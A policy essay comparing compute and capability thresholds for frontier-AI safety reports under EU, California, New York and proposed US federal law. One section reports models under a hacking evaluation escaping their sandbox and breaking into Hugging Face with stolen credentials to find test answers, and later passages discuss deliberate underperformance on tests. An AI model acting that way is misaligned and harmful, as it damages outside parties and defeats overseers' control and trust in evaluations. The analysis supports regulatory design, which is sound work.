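### The Model Report goes to the AI Office

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, but it does not require them to publish a safety report. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document from July 2025, explains in detail how to meet these requirements, and companies can follow it to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on reports.

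Under that chapter, a company gives a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, by the time it puts the model on the market. The company may submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim one. The report describes the model and its expected uses, how the company identified and tested the risks, what safeguards it chose, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It also includes any available reports from outside evaluators. It can give more detail on these points than a system card, because the company does not have to write it for an audience that includes competitors.

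In Europe, signatories publish a summarised version of this only if, and as far as, it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out commercially sensitive material. A company could therefore comply fully while the public sees little or nothing about its tests.

The Code also contains a stricter version of the argument OpenAI made for GPT-4.1. It reduces several duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the full process. To use this rule, a company must run suitable benchmarks on both models, rather than just state that the new one is less intelligent, and find that the new one scores at most negligibly higher. It must also know of no difference in behaviour, access or safeguards that would raise the risk.

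### New York and the federal bill

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed considerably after the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of 4 December 2026 no company has to comply with it yet.

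New York's amended definition closely follows California's. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, quotes it as covering foundation models trained with "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The law applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, which in practice will include any model sold nationally. It has two tiers of duties, and AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* puts the threshold for large developers at $500 million in annual revenue, as in California. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026) lists the main requirements as filing disclosures, publishing detailed risk-management documents and reporting safety incidents. Companies that already comply with California's law should find most of New York's requirements familiar.

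The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that they then divided it into separate bills. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on 23 July, which now contains the proposed federal definition.

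The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies much of SB 53, including the 10^26 threshold and the report at deployment. Unlike SB 53, it defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a company deploys a model that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its three examples, which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also uses, are allowing customers to fine-tune the model, releasing the weights and adding a feature. The definition is helpful for changes in access but odd for retraining, which can make a model much more capable without any change in how the company deploys it. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write more detailed criteria.

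The bill would let the department raise the compute threshold but never lower it. The department could keep harmless models outside the law as training budgets grow, but it could not respond if dangerous models came to need less compute to train.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. Its July version would stop states from imposing new obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline, but not the full text, of a proposal that would let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

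| Law | Compute threshold | Document | Reader | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Transparency report at release; risk summaries only above $500 million in revenue | Public, with redactions | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | 10^25 FLOP, open to rebuttal | Model Report around release | AI Office; public gets a summary at most | Applies since 2 August 2025; older models have until 2 August 2027 |
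| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Disclosures and risk-management documents | State and public | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| United States, FRONTIER Act | 10^26 FLOP | Transparency report at release | Public, with redactions | Bill in a House committee |

### A model between the thresholds

The gap between 10^25 and 10^26 is wide enough to matter. Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, its pre-training takes:

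6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost ten times the European threshold but 4% below California's. If the company released the model at this point, it would have to notify the Commission and, as a signatory of the Code, send the AI Office a Model Report. California would not require a transparency report.

The company then spends another 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning. This raises the total to 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP, so the next release needs a report in California as well. The model crosses the threshold after the first 4 × 10^24 FLOP of this extra training.

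The method of counting can decide the result when a model is this close to the threshold. The formula is an approximation that leaves out some operations, and a 5% error would be enough to move the model across the threshold before the reinforcement learning began. The Commission's guidelines allow estimates within a 30% margin of error, but SB 53 gives no margin. A developer that wanted to avoid the Californian report could also plan to end training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, with very little loss in the model's ability.

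### How the laws would treat a release like GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 before any of these laws applied. If it released the same model in December 2026, its statement that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" would have no legal effect in California. SB 53 has no exception for models that are weaker than the company's flagship, cheaper, or limited to developers using the API. Only the training compute would matter, and OpenAI has never disclosed it:

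- Above 10^26 FLOP, OpenAI would have to publish a transparency report by the time of release, with summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments.
- Between 10^25 and 10^26, California would require nothing. In Europe, OpenAI would have to notify the Commission and send the AI Office a Model Report.
- Below 10^25, there would be no report under either law unless the Commission designated the model.

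The middle case seems the most likely. GPT-4, released two years earlier, took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and OpenAI probably used at least half as much for GPT-4.1, a better model. GPT-4.1's low price suggests that it was considerably smaller than GPT-4.5. But this is a guess based on prices and release dates, and the training compute of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini and nano is even harder to estimate.

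If the guess is right, the Californian law would not have required the report critics wanted in April 2025. In Europe, OpenAI could have contested the presumption by pointing out that GPT-4.1 was well behind o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on difficult science and mathematics tests, but it would have had to give the Commission more evidence than it gave the public.

If GPT-4.1 had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to summarise any biology and hacking assessments under its framework. OpenAI published no such summary for this model. The report could still have left out the model's poor jailbreak score and a warning that customers should rewrite their security instructions, because SB 53 would not have required either.

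Because GPT-4.1 was on the market before 2 August 2025, OpenAI has until 2 August 2027 to bring it into line with the EU AI Act. OpenAI may well withdraw it from the API before then.

### Why legislators chose compute

Compute has practical advantages that are easy to underrate. The first is timing. A developer has to reserve chips and electricity long before a large training run, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use. Suppose it plans to run 50,000 chips for 60 days. If each can do 10^15 operations a second, about the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 in common training formats, and the run achieves 40% of the peak, the total is:

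50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5,184,000 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP

The company would know before training that California's law was likely to apply, so it could hire evaluators and plan tests while the model trained. With a capability threshold, it might not learn that a report was due until the finished model reached that threshold in a test a few days before launch.

Training compute is easy to count because the developer already keeps records of its chips and running time. It can check the total from these records against the one calculated from parameters and tokens. A regulator with access to the records could make the same comparison, which would make a false figure fairly hard to defend. A dispute about whether a model gives a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon is much harder to resolve. SB 53's instructions for reviewing the definition favour tests that are simple, that developers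 can apply early and that outsiders can verify. A compute threshold is simple and can be applied early, but outsiders can't verify the figure because developers don't have to publish it.

A high threshold spares small companies and university laboratories. Training runs of this size cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations will cross the threshold by accident. In 2025 it was also reasonable to expect the most expensive models to usually be the most capable. The Assembly committee's analysis attributes most progress in AI to scaling, which means using more resources in training.

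Training compute works well for identifying companies that should take notice, but less well for deciding which individual models should get a safety report.

### Ability without more training compute

Training compute is a poor guide to whether GPT-5 counts as frontier. In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that OpenAI had probably used less of it for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had found that adding reinforcement learning to a smaller model gained more, for the same money, than pre-training a larger one. Epoch expected the drop to be temporary, since OpenAI would eventually scale up both reinforcement learning and pre-training. But for at least one generation, ranking the two models by training compute gave the wrong order, because OpenAI had described GPT-4.5 as not a frontier model and treated GPT-5 as High capability in biology and chemistry.

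DeepSeek's R1 is a clearer example, because the company published the figures. Its base model, V3, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of California's. DeepSeek said the additional training that turned V3 into R1 cost only $294,000. When the company released R1 in January 2025, it reported that the model roughly matched o1 in mathematics and programming. Although R1 was close to the best in the world in those subjects, California's law would not have required a report on it, and the EU would not have presumed that it posed systemic risk.

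Distillation causes a related problem. Imagine a model with a trillion parameters and 2 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute. Its developer has it write 10 trillion tokens of text, then trains a model with 20 billion parameters on them:

- Training the small model takes 6 × (2 × 10^10) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Writing the text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × (10^12) × 10^13 = 2 × 10^25 FLOP.
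- Training the large model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

The small model is below both thresholds if only its own training compute counts. If the compute used to generate its synthetic data also counts, as the AI Act's recitals suggest, the total is about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds the European threshold. The total exceeds California's threshold only if the large model's training compute is added too, which SB 53 doesn't mention. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission's guidelines allow the original model's compute to be counted toward a distilled model's total, but that passage concerns the lower threshold for counting as a general-purpose model. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

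Another gap appears when one company modifies another's model. Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, removes its refusals by fine-tuning and releases the result. The new version's total training compute is still above 10^26 FLOP, but SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute on the model themselves. The start-up has not, so it owes no report, and the original developer did not release this version. The EU's guidelines make a company responsible for a model it has modified only if the modification took more than about a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning rarely comes close to that, although a tiny amount of fine-tuning changed GPT-4.1's behaviour in the experiments on emergent misalignment.

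None of these laws counts test-time compute, the computation a model uses when it answers. A company can get better results from an existing model by letting it reason for longer. Whether California then requires a new report depends on how the company has defined a substantial modification.

A fixed threshold will also cover too many models as training compute grows. The committee cites a projection that some models in 2026 would use about 100 times as much training compute as those of 2023. If GPT-4 is the baseline, that is 2 × 10^27 FLOP, 20 times California's threshold of 10^26, and many mid-range models would exceed the threshold too. Covering a harmless model is less serious than missing a dangerous one, since a short report takes little work, but it weakens the claim that the law covers only frontier models.

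Governor Gavin Newsom made a version of this criticism in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill with the same 10^26 threshold. He vetoed it partly because a focus on the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the threshold. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, so an arbitrary threshold does less damage than it would in a law that controlled how companies build models. His objection still applies when readers take the absence of a report as evidence that a model is safe.

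### Models that never leave the company

All of these public reports are due only when a model is released, so a company can use a model internally for months, for research, programming or tests, without publishing anything about it. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that such a model can harm outsiders before it has any customers.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks so that it could see the models' full ability. The models were in a sandbox, an isolated network whose only connection to the internet was a service for downloading software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine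 inside OpenAI's research network, and reached one with internet access.

According to OpenAI, the models then reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. It detected and stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI traced it to the evaluation.

SB 53 did not require a transparency report for the unreleased model because OpenAI had not deployed it. The law covers internal use mostly through confidential reporting to the state. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, an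 earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days. KQED concludes that OpenAI did not have to report the breach, because the law covers only incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic harm and excludes safety evaluations of this kind. KQED is probably right about harm, since there are no known injuries and no sign that the damage came near $1 billion.

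But the exclusion for evaluations is narrower than KQED suggests. It appears in only one of the four categories of incident, which covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, unless it does so in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, and the company had not asked the models to deceive it or leave the sandbox, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion did not apply. The state would still have to show that exploiting the flaw was deceptive and that it demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so it is doubtful that OpenAI had to report the incident. KQED also says this duty falls on the largest developers, but it applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

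The public learned about the breach because Hugging Face disclosed it and OpenAI then chose to explain its part. KQED points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures, and that the others may have had failures they didn't disclose.

The FRONTIER Act would close part of this gap. It would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department, and its definition of such an incident includes "loss of control" of a frontier model even if nobody is hurt. The escape from OpenAI's sandbox would very likely qualify. These reports would also be confidential, with only anonymous totals going to Congress each year, so the public would still learn about a particular incident only if the company or its victim disclosed it.

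## Disclosure triggered by measured capability

DeepSeek's R1 fell far below both compute thresholds, although it was close to the best models in mathematics and programming. A capability threshold avoids missing such models. It requires a safety report when a model reaches a measured level of ability, however little compute the developer used, but that ability is hard to measure.

### The California Report's comparison of thresholds

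The most useful comparison of the options comes from Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Governor Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, and the group finished it in June 2025, before he signed SB 53. They define a threshold as a simple rule that compares some quantity with a set value and gives extra duties to whoever exceeds it. The quantity can be:

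- a property of the developer, such as its number of employees;
- the cost of making the model, including training compute;
- a property of the model, such as its score on a test of finding software flaws;
- the model's impact, such as its number of commercial users.

A capability threshold is based on a property of the model. Similarly, American law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million in any part a child can reach, and a laboratory tests the product itself.

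Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to start with the quantity closest to the rule's purpose. For a rule meant to discourage misuse of a dangerous ability, that means testing for the ability. Policymakers should then consider when the quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it.

| Quantity | When it is known | How hard it is to measure | Whether outsiders can check it |
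|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly, before training | Fairly settled methods | Perhaps, with access to the computing facilities |
| Test results | After development | Little agreement on which tests to trust | Yes, by repeating the tests |
| Use and impact | After release | Hard, especially for open models | Partly, by monitoring the market |

Compute can be known earlier and is easier to measure, but outsiders can check test results more easily. This matters because, as Bommasani and colleagues warn, a policy can fail if companies alone decide whether it applies to them. They cite an earlier AI rule in New York under which few companies did what it intended.

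The California Report on Frontier AI Policy concludes that compute thresholds should not stand alone and may work best as an easy-to-apply first filter. It calls thresholds based on risk evaluations and observed impact "promising" but notes practical problems, mainly deciding which evaluations are trustworthy enough. More than 60 people and organisations commented on the draft. Those who discussed compute thresholds all acknowledged significant flaws but disagreed about whether to keep them. The legislature kept a compute threshold in SB 53.

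### The argument and its critics

The argument for a capability threshold runs as follows:

1. A developer owes the public a safety report because of what its model can do.
2. Developers gain from a narrow definition of "frontier", so they shouldn't be free to adjust it for each release.
3. Training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do.
4. Testers can measure the relevant abilities well enough to compare a model with a set level.
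5. So a report should be due when a model reaches a measured level that the rule fixed in advance.

Measured capability is the right trigger for disclosure about catastrophic misuse, but it misses other risks. GPT-4.1 was less capable than o3 but more likely to help with crimes, and a model with hundreds of millions of users can cause harm without exceptional capabilities. Bommasani and colleagues suggest a threshold based on impact for risks that come from wide use.

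Some evidence supports the claim about incentives. According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the three leading developers have all weakened or sidestepped their safety promises within the past two years. ARI campaigns for binding federal rules, so other observers might describe the same changes more favorably. Companies also have a reason to call their models "frontier", since the label helps sell them. But a company that can choose the definition after seeing the test results can advertise a model as frontier without treating it as frontier for compliance.

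*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design but only 10^24 in another that computes for longer when it answers. Ansari still considers compute thresholds useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look.

Most critics dispute that testers can measure the abilities well enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that nobody agrees on which properties of a model are dangerous or how to measure them, and that one purpose of regulation is to find out. They therefore think it unwise to make the law's application depend on the answers. They would cautiously consider a trigger for models that clearly show highly dangerous abilities.

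*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) objects that capability tests cannot reveal failures nobody has thought of. It would keep compute as the main trigger and use the tests to adjust the compute threshold over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also prefers compute, because a compute trigger burdens only a few companies, each of which does a frontier training run once or twice a year.

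ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes rules that would first cover developers that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would later adopt "a workable capabilities-based definition" with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models. The federal government already uses a capability threshold for one purpose. That threshold is a classified level of hacking ability, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

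Ball and Ramakrishnan's doubts are strongest for tendencies such as deceiving developers, where researchers dispute whether laboratory experiments predict behaviour in ordinary use. They are weaker for hacking, because a model either breaks into the test computer and retrieves the hidden string or it doesn't. People can still disagree about how well success in the test predicts success in real attacks.

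### General ability or a specific danger

A capability threshold can use a general score or a test for a particular danger. One general score is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. This makes it possible to compare models released so far apart that no single benchmark suits both. A regulator would need to do little testing of its own, because developers and outside researchers already run the benchmarks. Developers also have a commercial reason to score well, so few would want to fake a low result.

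But a general capability score can miss a specialised model. ESM3, for example, designs proteins, and its ability would hardly show in tests of mathematics or programming. Its developers trained it with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could still designate it as a model with systemic risk, because it is among the best models in its field and the AI Act's criteria include a model's types of input and output. Brundage and colleagues' proposal to set several thresholds, any one of which is sufficient, would also cover such a model.

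Tests for specific dangers measure what a safety report is supposed to warn about. They are more expensive, and a regulator has to decide how to combine the results for different dangers. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents a public tool that grades models on four risks from the EU's code of practice and lets users switch between the average and the worst result. In a legal trigger, that choice could decide whether a report is due. Suppose a model's danger scores are 20, 20, 20 and 80, and the threshold is 50. The average is 35, which is below the threshold, but the worst score is well above it. The worst score is the better trigger because being bad at hacking does not reduce the danger from a model that can help someone build a biological weapon.

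### A fixed level or the distance from the best model

A relative threshold covers models that come within some distance of the most capable one. The Seoul commitments and the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities both work this way. Such a threshold can miss a dangerous model that is well behind the best one, especially when the best models are improving quickly.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which describes tests of two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from exercises for people with little security experience to problems for experts. It also had the models attack simulated networks, including a company network where the attack had 32 steps and would take a human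 expert about 20 hours.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On the company network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. From such results, AISI estimated that recent open models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The estimate slightly understates the gap for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was five months behind on the short tasks but did worse on the network than a model seven months older. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier put the general gap at four to eight months, using other organisations' data.

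OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. GLM-5.2 therefore matched, at least on short tasks, a model that OpenAI thought needed special safeguards. By then GPT-5.3-Codex was no longer near the best. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded. The table applies four possible rules to GLM-5.2 and to an imaginary model released in March 2027 with the same ability on short tasks.

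| Rule for hacking ability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Equally capable model, March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the best model | No report | No report |
| No more than 3 months behind | No report | No report |
| No more than 12 months behind | Report | No report |
| Reaches the level of GPT-5.3-Codex | Report | Report |

A one-year margin works for GLM-5.2, but any rule that compares models with each other will eventually exempt a model with a dangerous ability because better models exist. An attacker may still find the weaker model more suitable. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. V4-Pro occasionally refused, but AISI got around this by trying again. DeepSeek also can't recall the model's weights.

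AISI's figures cover only hacking and may not hold for later models. The Decoder reports that in a later test by AISI and CAISI, the open model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. A wider gap would make a relative rule worse, because the rule would exempt more models that had already reached the danger level.

Relative rules can also cover too much. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that a simple reading of the EU's definition would cover any of the most advanced models, even one with nearly perfect safeguards. The paper concludes that the Commission must also show that the model poses a systemic risk.

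The reference model is also hard to identify. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on Epoch's index has changed 17 times since early 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. The reference model could therefore change between the start of a developer's final tests and the release. When Claude Fable 5 took first place, ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for it and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro, a difference small enough to be measurement error.

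The best argument for a relative rule is that danger depends on defences. If software companies spend a year using better models to find and repair flaws, a model with last year's hacking ability will find fewer targets. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. A regulator could allow for this by raising a fixed level once evidence shows that defences have improved. A relative rule would exempt the older ability as soon as rivals released something better, even if companies had not repaired the flaws.

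### The previous release or the last full report

A rule can also compare a model with its developer's earlier ones, and the choice of baseline then matters as much as it did for effective compute. The example here applies a hypothetical 3-point rule to the actual scores of four OpenAI models on Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Index score | Gain over previous model | Gain over GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
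| GPT-5.2 | 153.8 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.2 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.6 | 2.4 | 4.8 |

Suppose GPT-5.2 has a full report, and the law requires another whenever a model gains at least 3 points. If the law measures each gain from the previous model, none of the next three models needs a report, even though GPT-5.5 is 4.8 points above GPT-5.2. If the law measures from the last model with a full report, GPT-5.5 needs a new one. The example shows a weakness in the first version of the rule, not a lapse by OpenAI, which published safety reports for both GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5.

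Frequent releases make the weakness worse. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 3 points is about 11 weeks of progress. A company that kept pace with the frontier and released a model every two months would gain about 2.3 points each time and never have to publish a report under the release-by-release rule.

The example also shows the limits of a general score, since only a hacking test would have picked out GPT-5.3-Codex. The release gained just 2.1 points over GPT-5.2, but it was the first model to pass all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. Measuring from the last model with a full report would have given the same 2.1 points, because that model was also GPT-5.2.

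A fixed level of 150 gives a simpler result, because all four models score above it and so need reports. The level lies between o3, which scored 147.1 in April 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro, which Epoch AI scored at 154.0 that November. As the field advances, though, most cheap models will also pass 150, and the rule will cover almost every release. That is acceptable if the rule requires only a short report, but wasteful if it requires months of expert testing.

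### The effect of measurement error

An error of one point can change the outcome under the 3-point rule. If GPT-5.5's true score were 159.6, its gain over GPT-5.4 would be 3.4 points and it would need a report. A similar error for GPT-5.3 Codex would raise its gain to 3.1 points. The same errors would not change the outcome under the fixed level of 150, because even GPT-5.2 scores 3.8 points above it.

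Comparing two models is riskier because both scores contain errors. If each has a standard error of one point and the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 points

A model with a true gain of 2.4 points then has about a one in three chance of a measured gain of 3 or more. A model with a true gain of 4.8 has about a one in ten chance of a measured gain below 3, and so of avoiding disclosure. These figures are rough because the errors may partly cancel if both models took the same benchmarks.

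A standard error of one point is realistic, since Epoch's 90% interval for o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5, which implies about that much. The interval for Gemini 3 Pro is much wider, from 151.5 to 158.4. A rule triggered by a 3-point change would depend on changes smaller than the uncertainty in some of the scores.

A fixed level has the same problem for models close to it. One remedy is to require a report unless the model's whole interval lies below the level. If the level were 150, o3 would clearly be exempt and Gemini 3 Pro would clearly be covered. A model with few test results would have a wide interval and would probably be covered, which would give its developer a reason to test it more thoroughly.

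### Objections to the measurements

Under a capability threshold, a developer has to test a model to find out whether testing is required, which can seem circular. This is a serious problem for rules that apply during training because, as Bommasani and colleagues note, a developer can't reasonably follow rules about its training data if it learns only afterwards that they applied. The problem is much less serious for a safety report, which is due at release, when the developer has a finished model to test. Rules can also avoid the circularity by requiring developers to run a small set of tests on every release and making only the full evaluation depend on the scores.

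Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that if finding a dangerous ability creates legal duties, a developer has a reason not to look for it. A rule can reduce this incentive by making the first tests compulsory and treating a missing result as a result above the threshold. It can't do much about a developer that runs the tests without trying hard.

Weak elicitation is therefore the most serious of these objections. OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss showed how much retraining can raise a model's biology scores. AISI says that it didn't pursue special elicitation for the open models, so it has probably slightly underestimated them. Even the number of attempts can decide the result. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hacking task each time, and a tester counts the task as solved if any attempt succeeds:

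- With 5 attempts, the chance of success is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%.
- With 16 attempts, it is 1 − 0.9^16, or 81%.

If the threshold were 50%, the same model would be below it in one laboratory and above it in another, so the rule has to specify the number of attempts, the tools, the reasoning effort and how refusals are scored. It should also treat high and low scores differently. A high score on a well-made test is good evidence that the model has the ability, but a low score may mean that the model was poorly prompted or deliberately underperformed. Retraining the model on similar tasks can expose some hidden ability, though nobody can be sure it exposes all of it.

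Benchmarks also saturate, which means that the best models score close to 100% and the test no longer separates them. Epoch fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, of the form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's index score, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and a sets how steep the curve is. On a benchmark with D = 140 and a = 0.2, a model with C = 150 scores 88%, one with C = 160 scores 98% and one with C = 170 scores 99.8%, so the benchmark would be nearly useless for ranking the two best models.

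A threshold only needs a test that separates models just below it from those just above it, even if that test can't rank the best models. The regulator should therefore choose benchmarks with a difficulty near the threshold. Saturation matters when every available test is too easy, as happened with GPT-5.3-Codex, whose hacking results did not settle whether it was High. Testers then need harder tasks, preferably while keeping some old ones for comparison. AISI now has 96 short hacking tasks but used 70 of them in its July study so that it could compare the results with those of earlier models.

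Finally, developers may tune their models to score just below the threshold. If a company does this by removing dangerous biology from the training data, and the model really knows less, the rule has made the model safer. Tuning is harmful when it lowers the score but leaves the ability intact, for instance by teaching the model to fail on questions that resemble the test. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* describes a partial defence that runs each benchmark question in its original form, then reworded with the same meaning, and then as part of a longer task in which the model acts as an agent. A model that fails only the original wording has probably learned to recognise the test questions.

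The objection about unknown dangers still stands, because a capability threshold can include only abilities that somebody has thought to measure. That is a good reason to keep a compute threshold as well, so that a very large model gets a full evaluation even if none of the listed tests finds a dangerous ability.

### A cheap screen before the full evaluation

A two-stage rule deals with most of these difficulties. It would work like this:

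1. Before release, the developer runs a fixed set of automated tests on every general-purpose model, with refusals removed, and publishes the scores.
2. If the model is clearly below the level on every test, the developer publishes only a short comparative report.
3. If the model reaches the level on any test, or comes too close to call, the developer carries out a full evaluation with expert elicitation and outside testers, and publishes a full report.

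Certain facts about a release, such as open weights or training on specialised biological data, should also send it straight to the full evaluation. Otherwise a model like ESM3 could pass the screen because the tests did not suit it.

OpenAI already has a similar internal procedure, with automated tests followed by a possible deep dive. Under the two-stage rule, though, the law would set the scores that trigger a full evaluation, and the developer would have to publish results even for models that passed the screen.

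The tests cost little to run. AISI allowed each model up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, so five attempts at each of 70 tasks would use at most 875 million tokens. AISI paid about $85 per 100 million tokens when it ran Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on its simulated networks. At that rate, the whole set would cost at most about $740. Writing good tests and keeping them secret costs far more, but developers can share that expense.

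The screening threshold should be low, because missing a dangerous model is usually worse than evaluating a harmless one. Suppose 100 models come out in a year and 10 are dangerous. A high threshold might flag 9 of the dangerous models and 18 of the others, leading to 27 full evaluations and one missed dangerous model. A lower threshold might flag all 10 and 45 of the others, leading to 55 full evaluations. Brundage and colleagues observe that people differ in which error they will tolerate, and suggest that regulators with technical knowledge could quickly exempt models that obviously don't need the full process.

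Ansari and Bommasani et al. would both use training compute as an easy first filter. Developers know a model's training compute before its test scores, but a filter set at either legal threshold would have missed R1. Catching such models would require a threshold around 10^24 FLOP, which would also flag many harmless ones. Automated tests on an unfinished version of the model would give the developer an early warning with fewer false alarms.

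### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that make models, which avoids having to classify the models. Ball joined the White House science office after writing the paper, and Ramakrishnan is at Yale University. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration.

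They compare AI developers with banks. A regulator can approve a drug as a single product because the drug doesn't change after it leaves the factory. A bank's products change constantly, and a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank as a whole. AI models also change after release, and some dangers have little to do with any particular model. A spy might steal a company's training methods, for example, or an employee might sabotage its safety tests.

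This approach also avoids the question of what counts as a new model, which California left open when it didn't define "substantially modified". A covered company would report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its models, including unreleased ones. Between these reports, it would have to disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or add a substantial risk of severe harm, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new product. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports are a voluntary version of the same idea.

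The obvious way to evade such a law is to divide the spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that this would be easy to notice in an industry with so few large developers.

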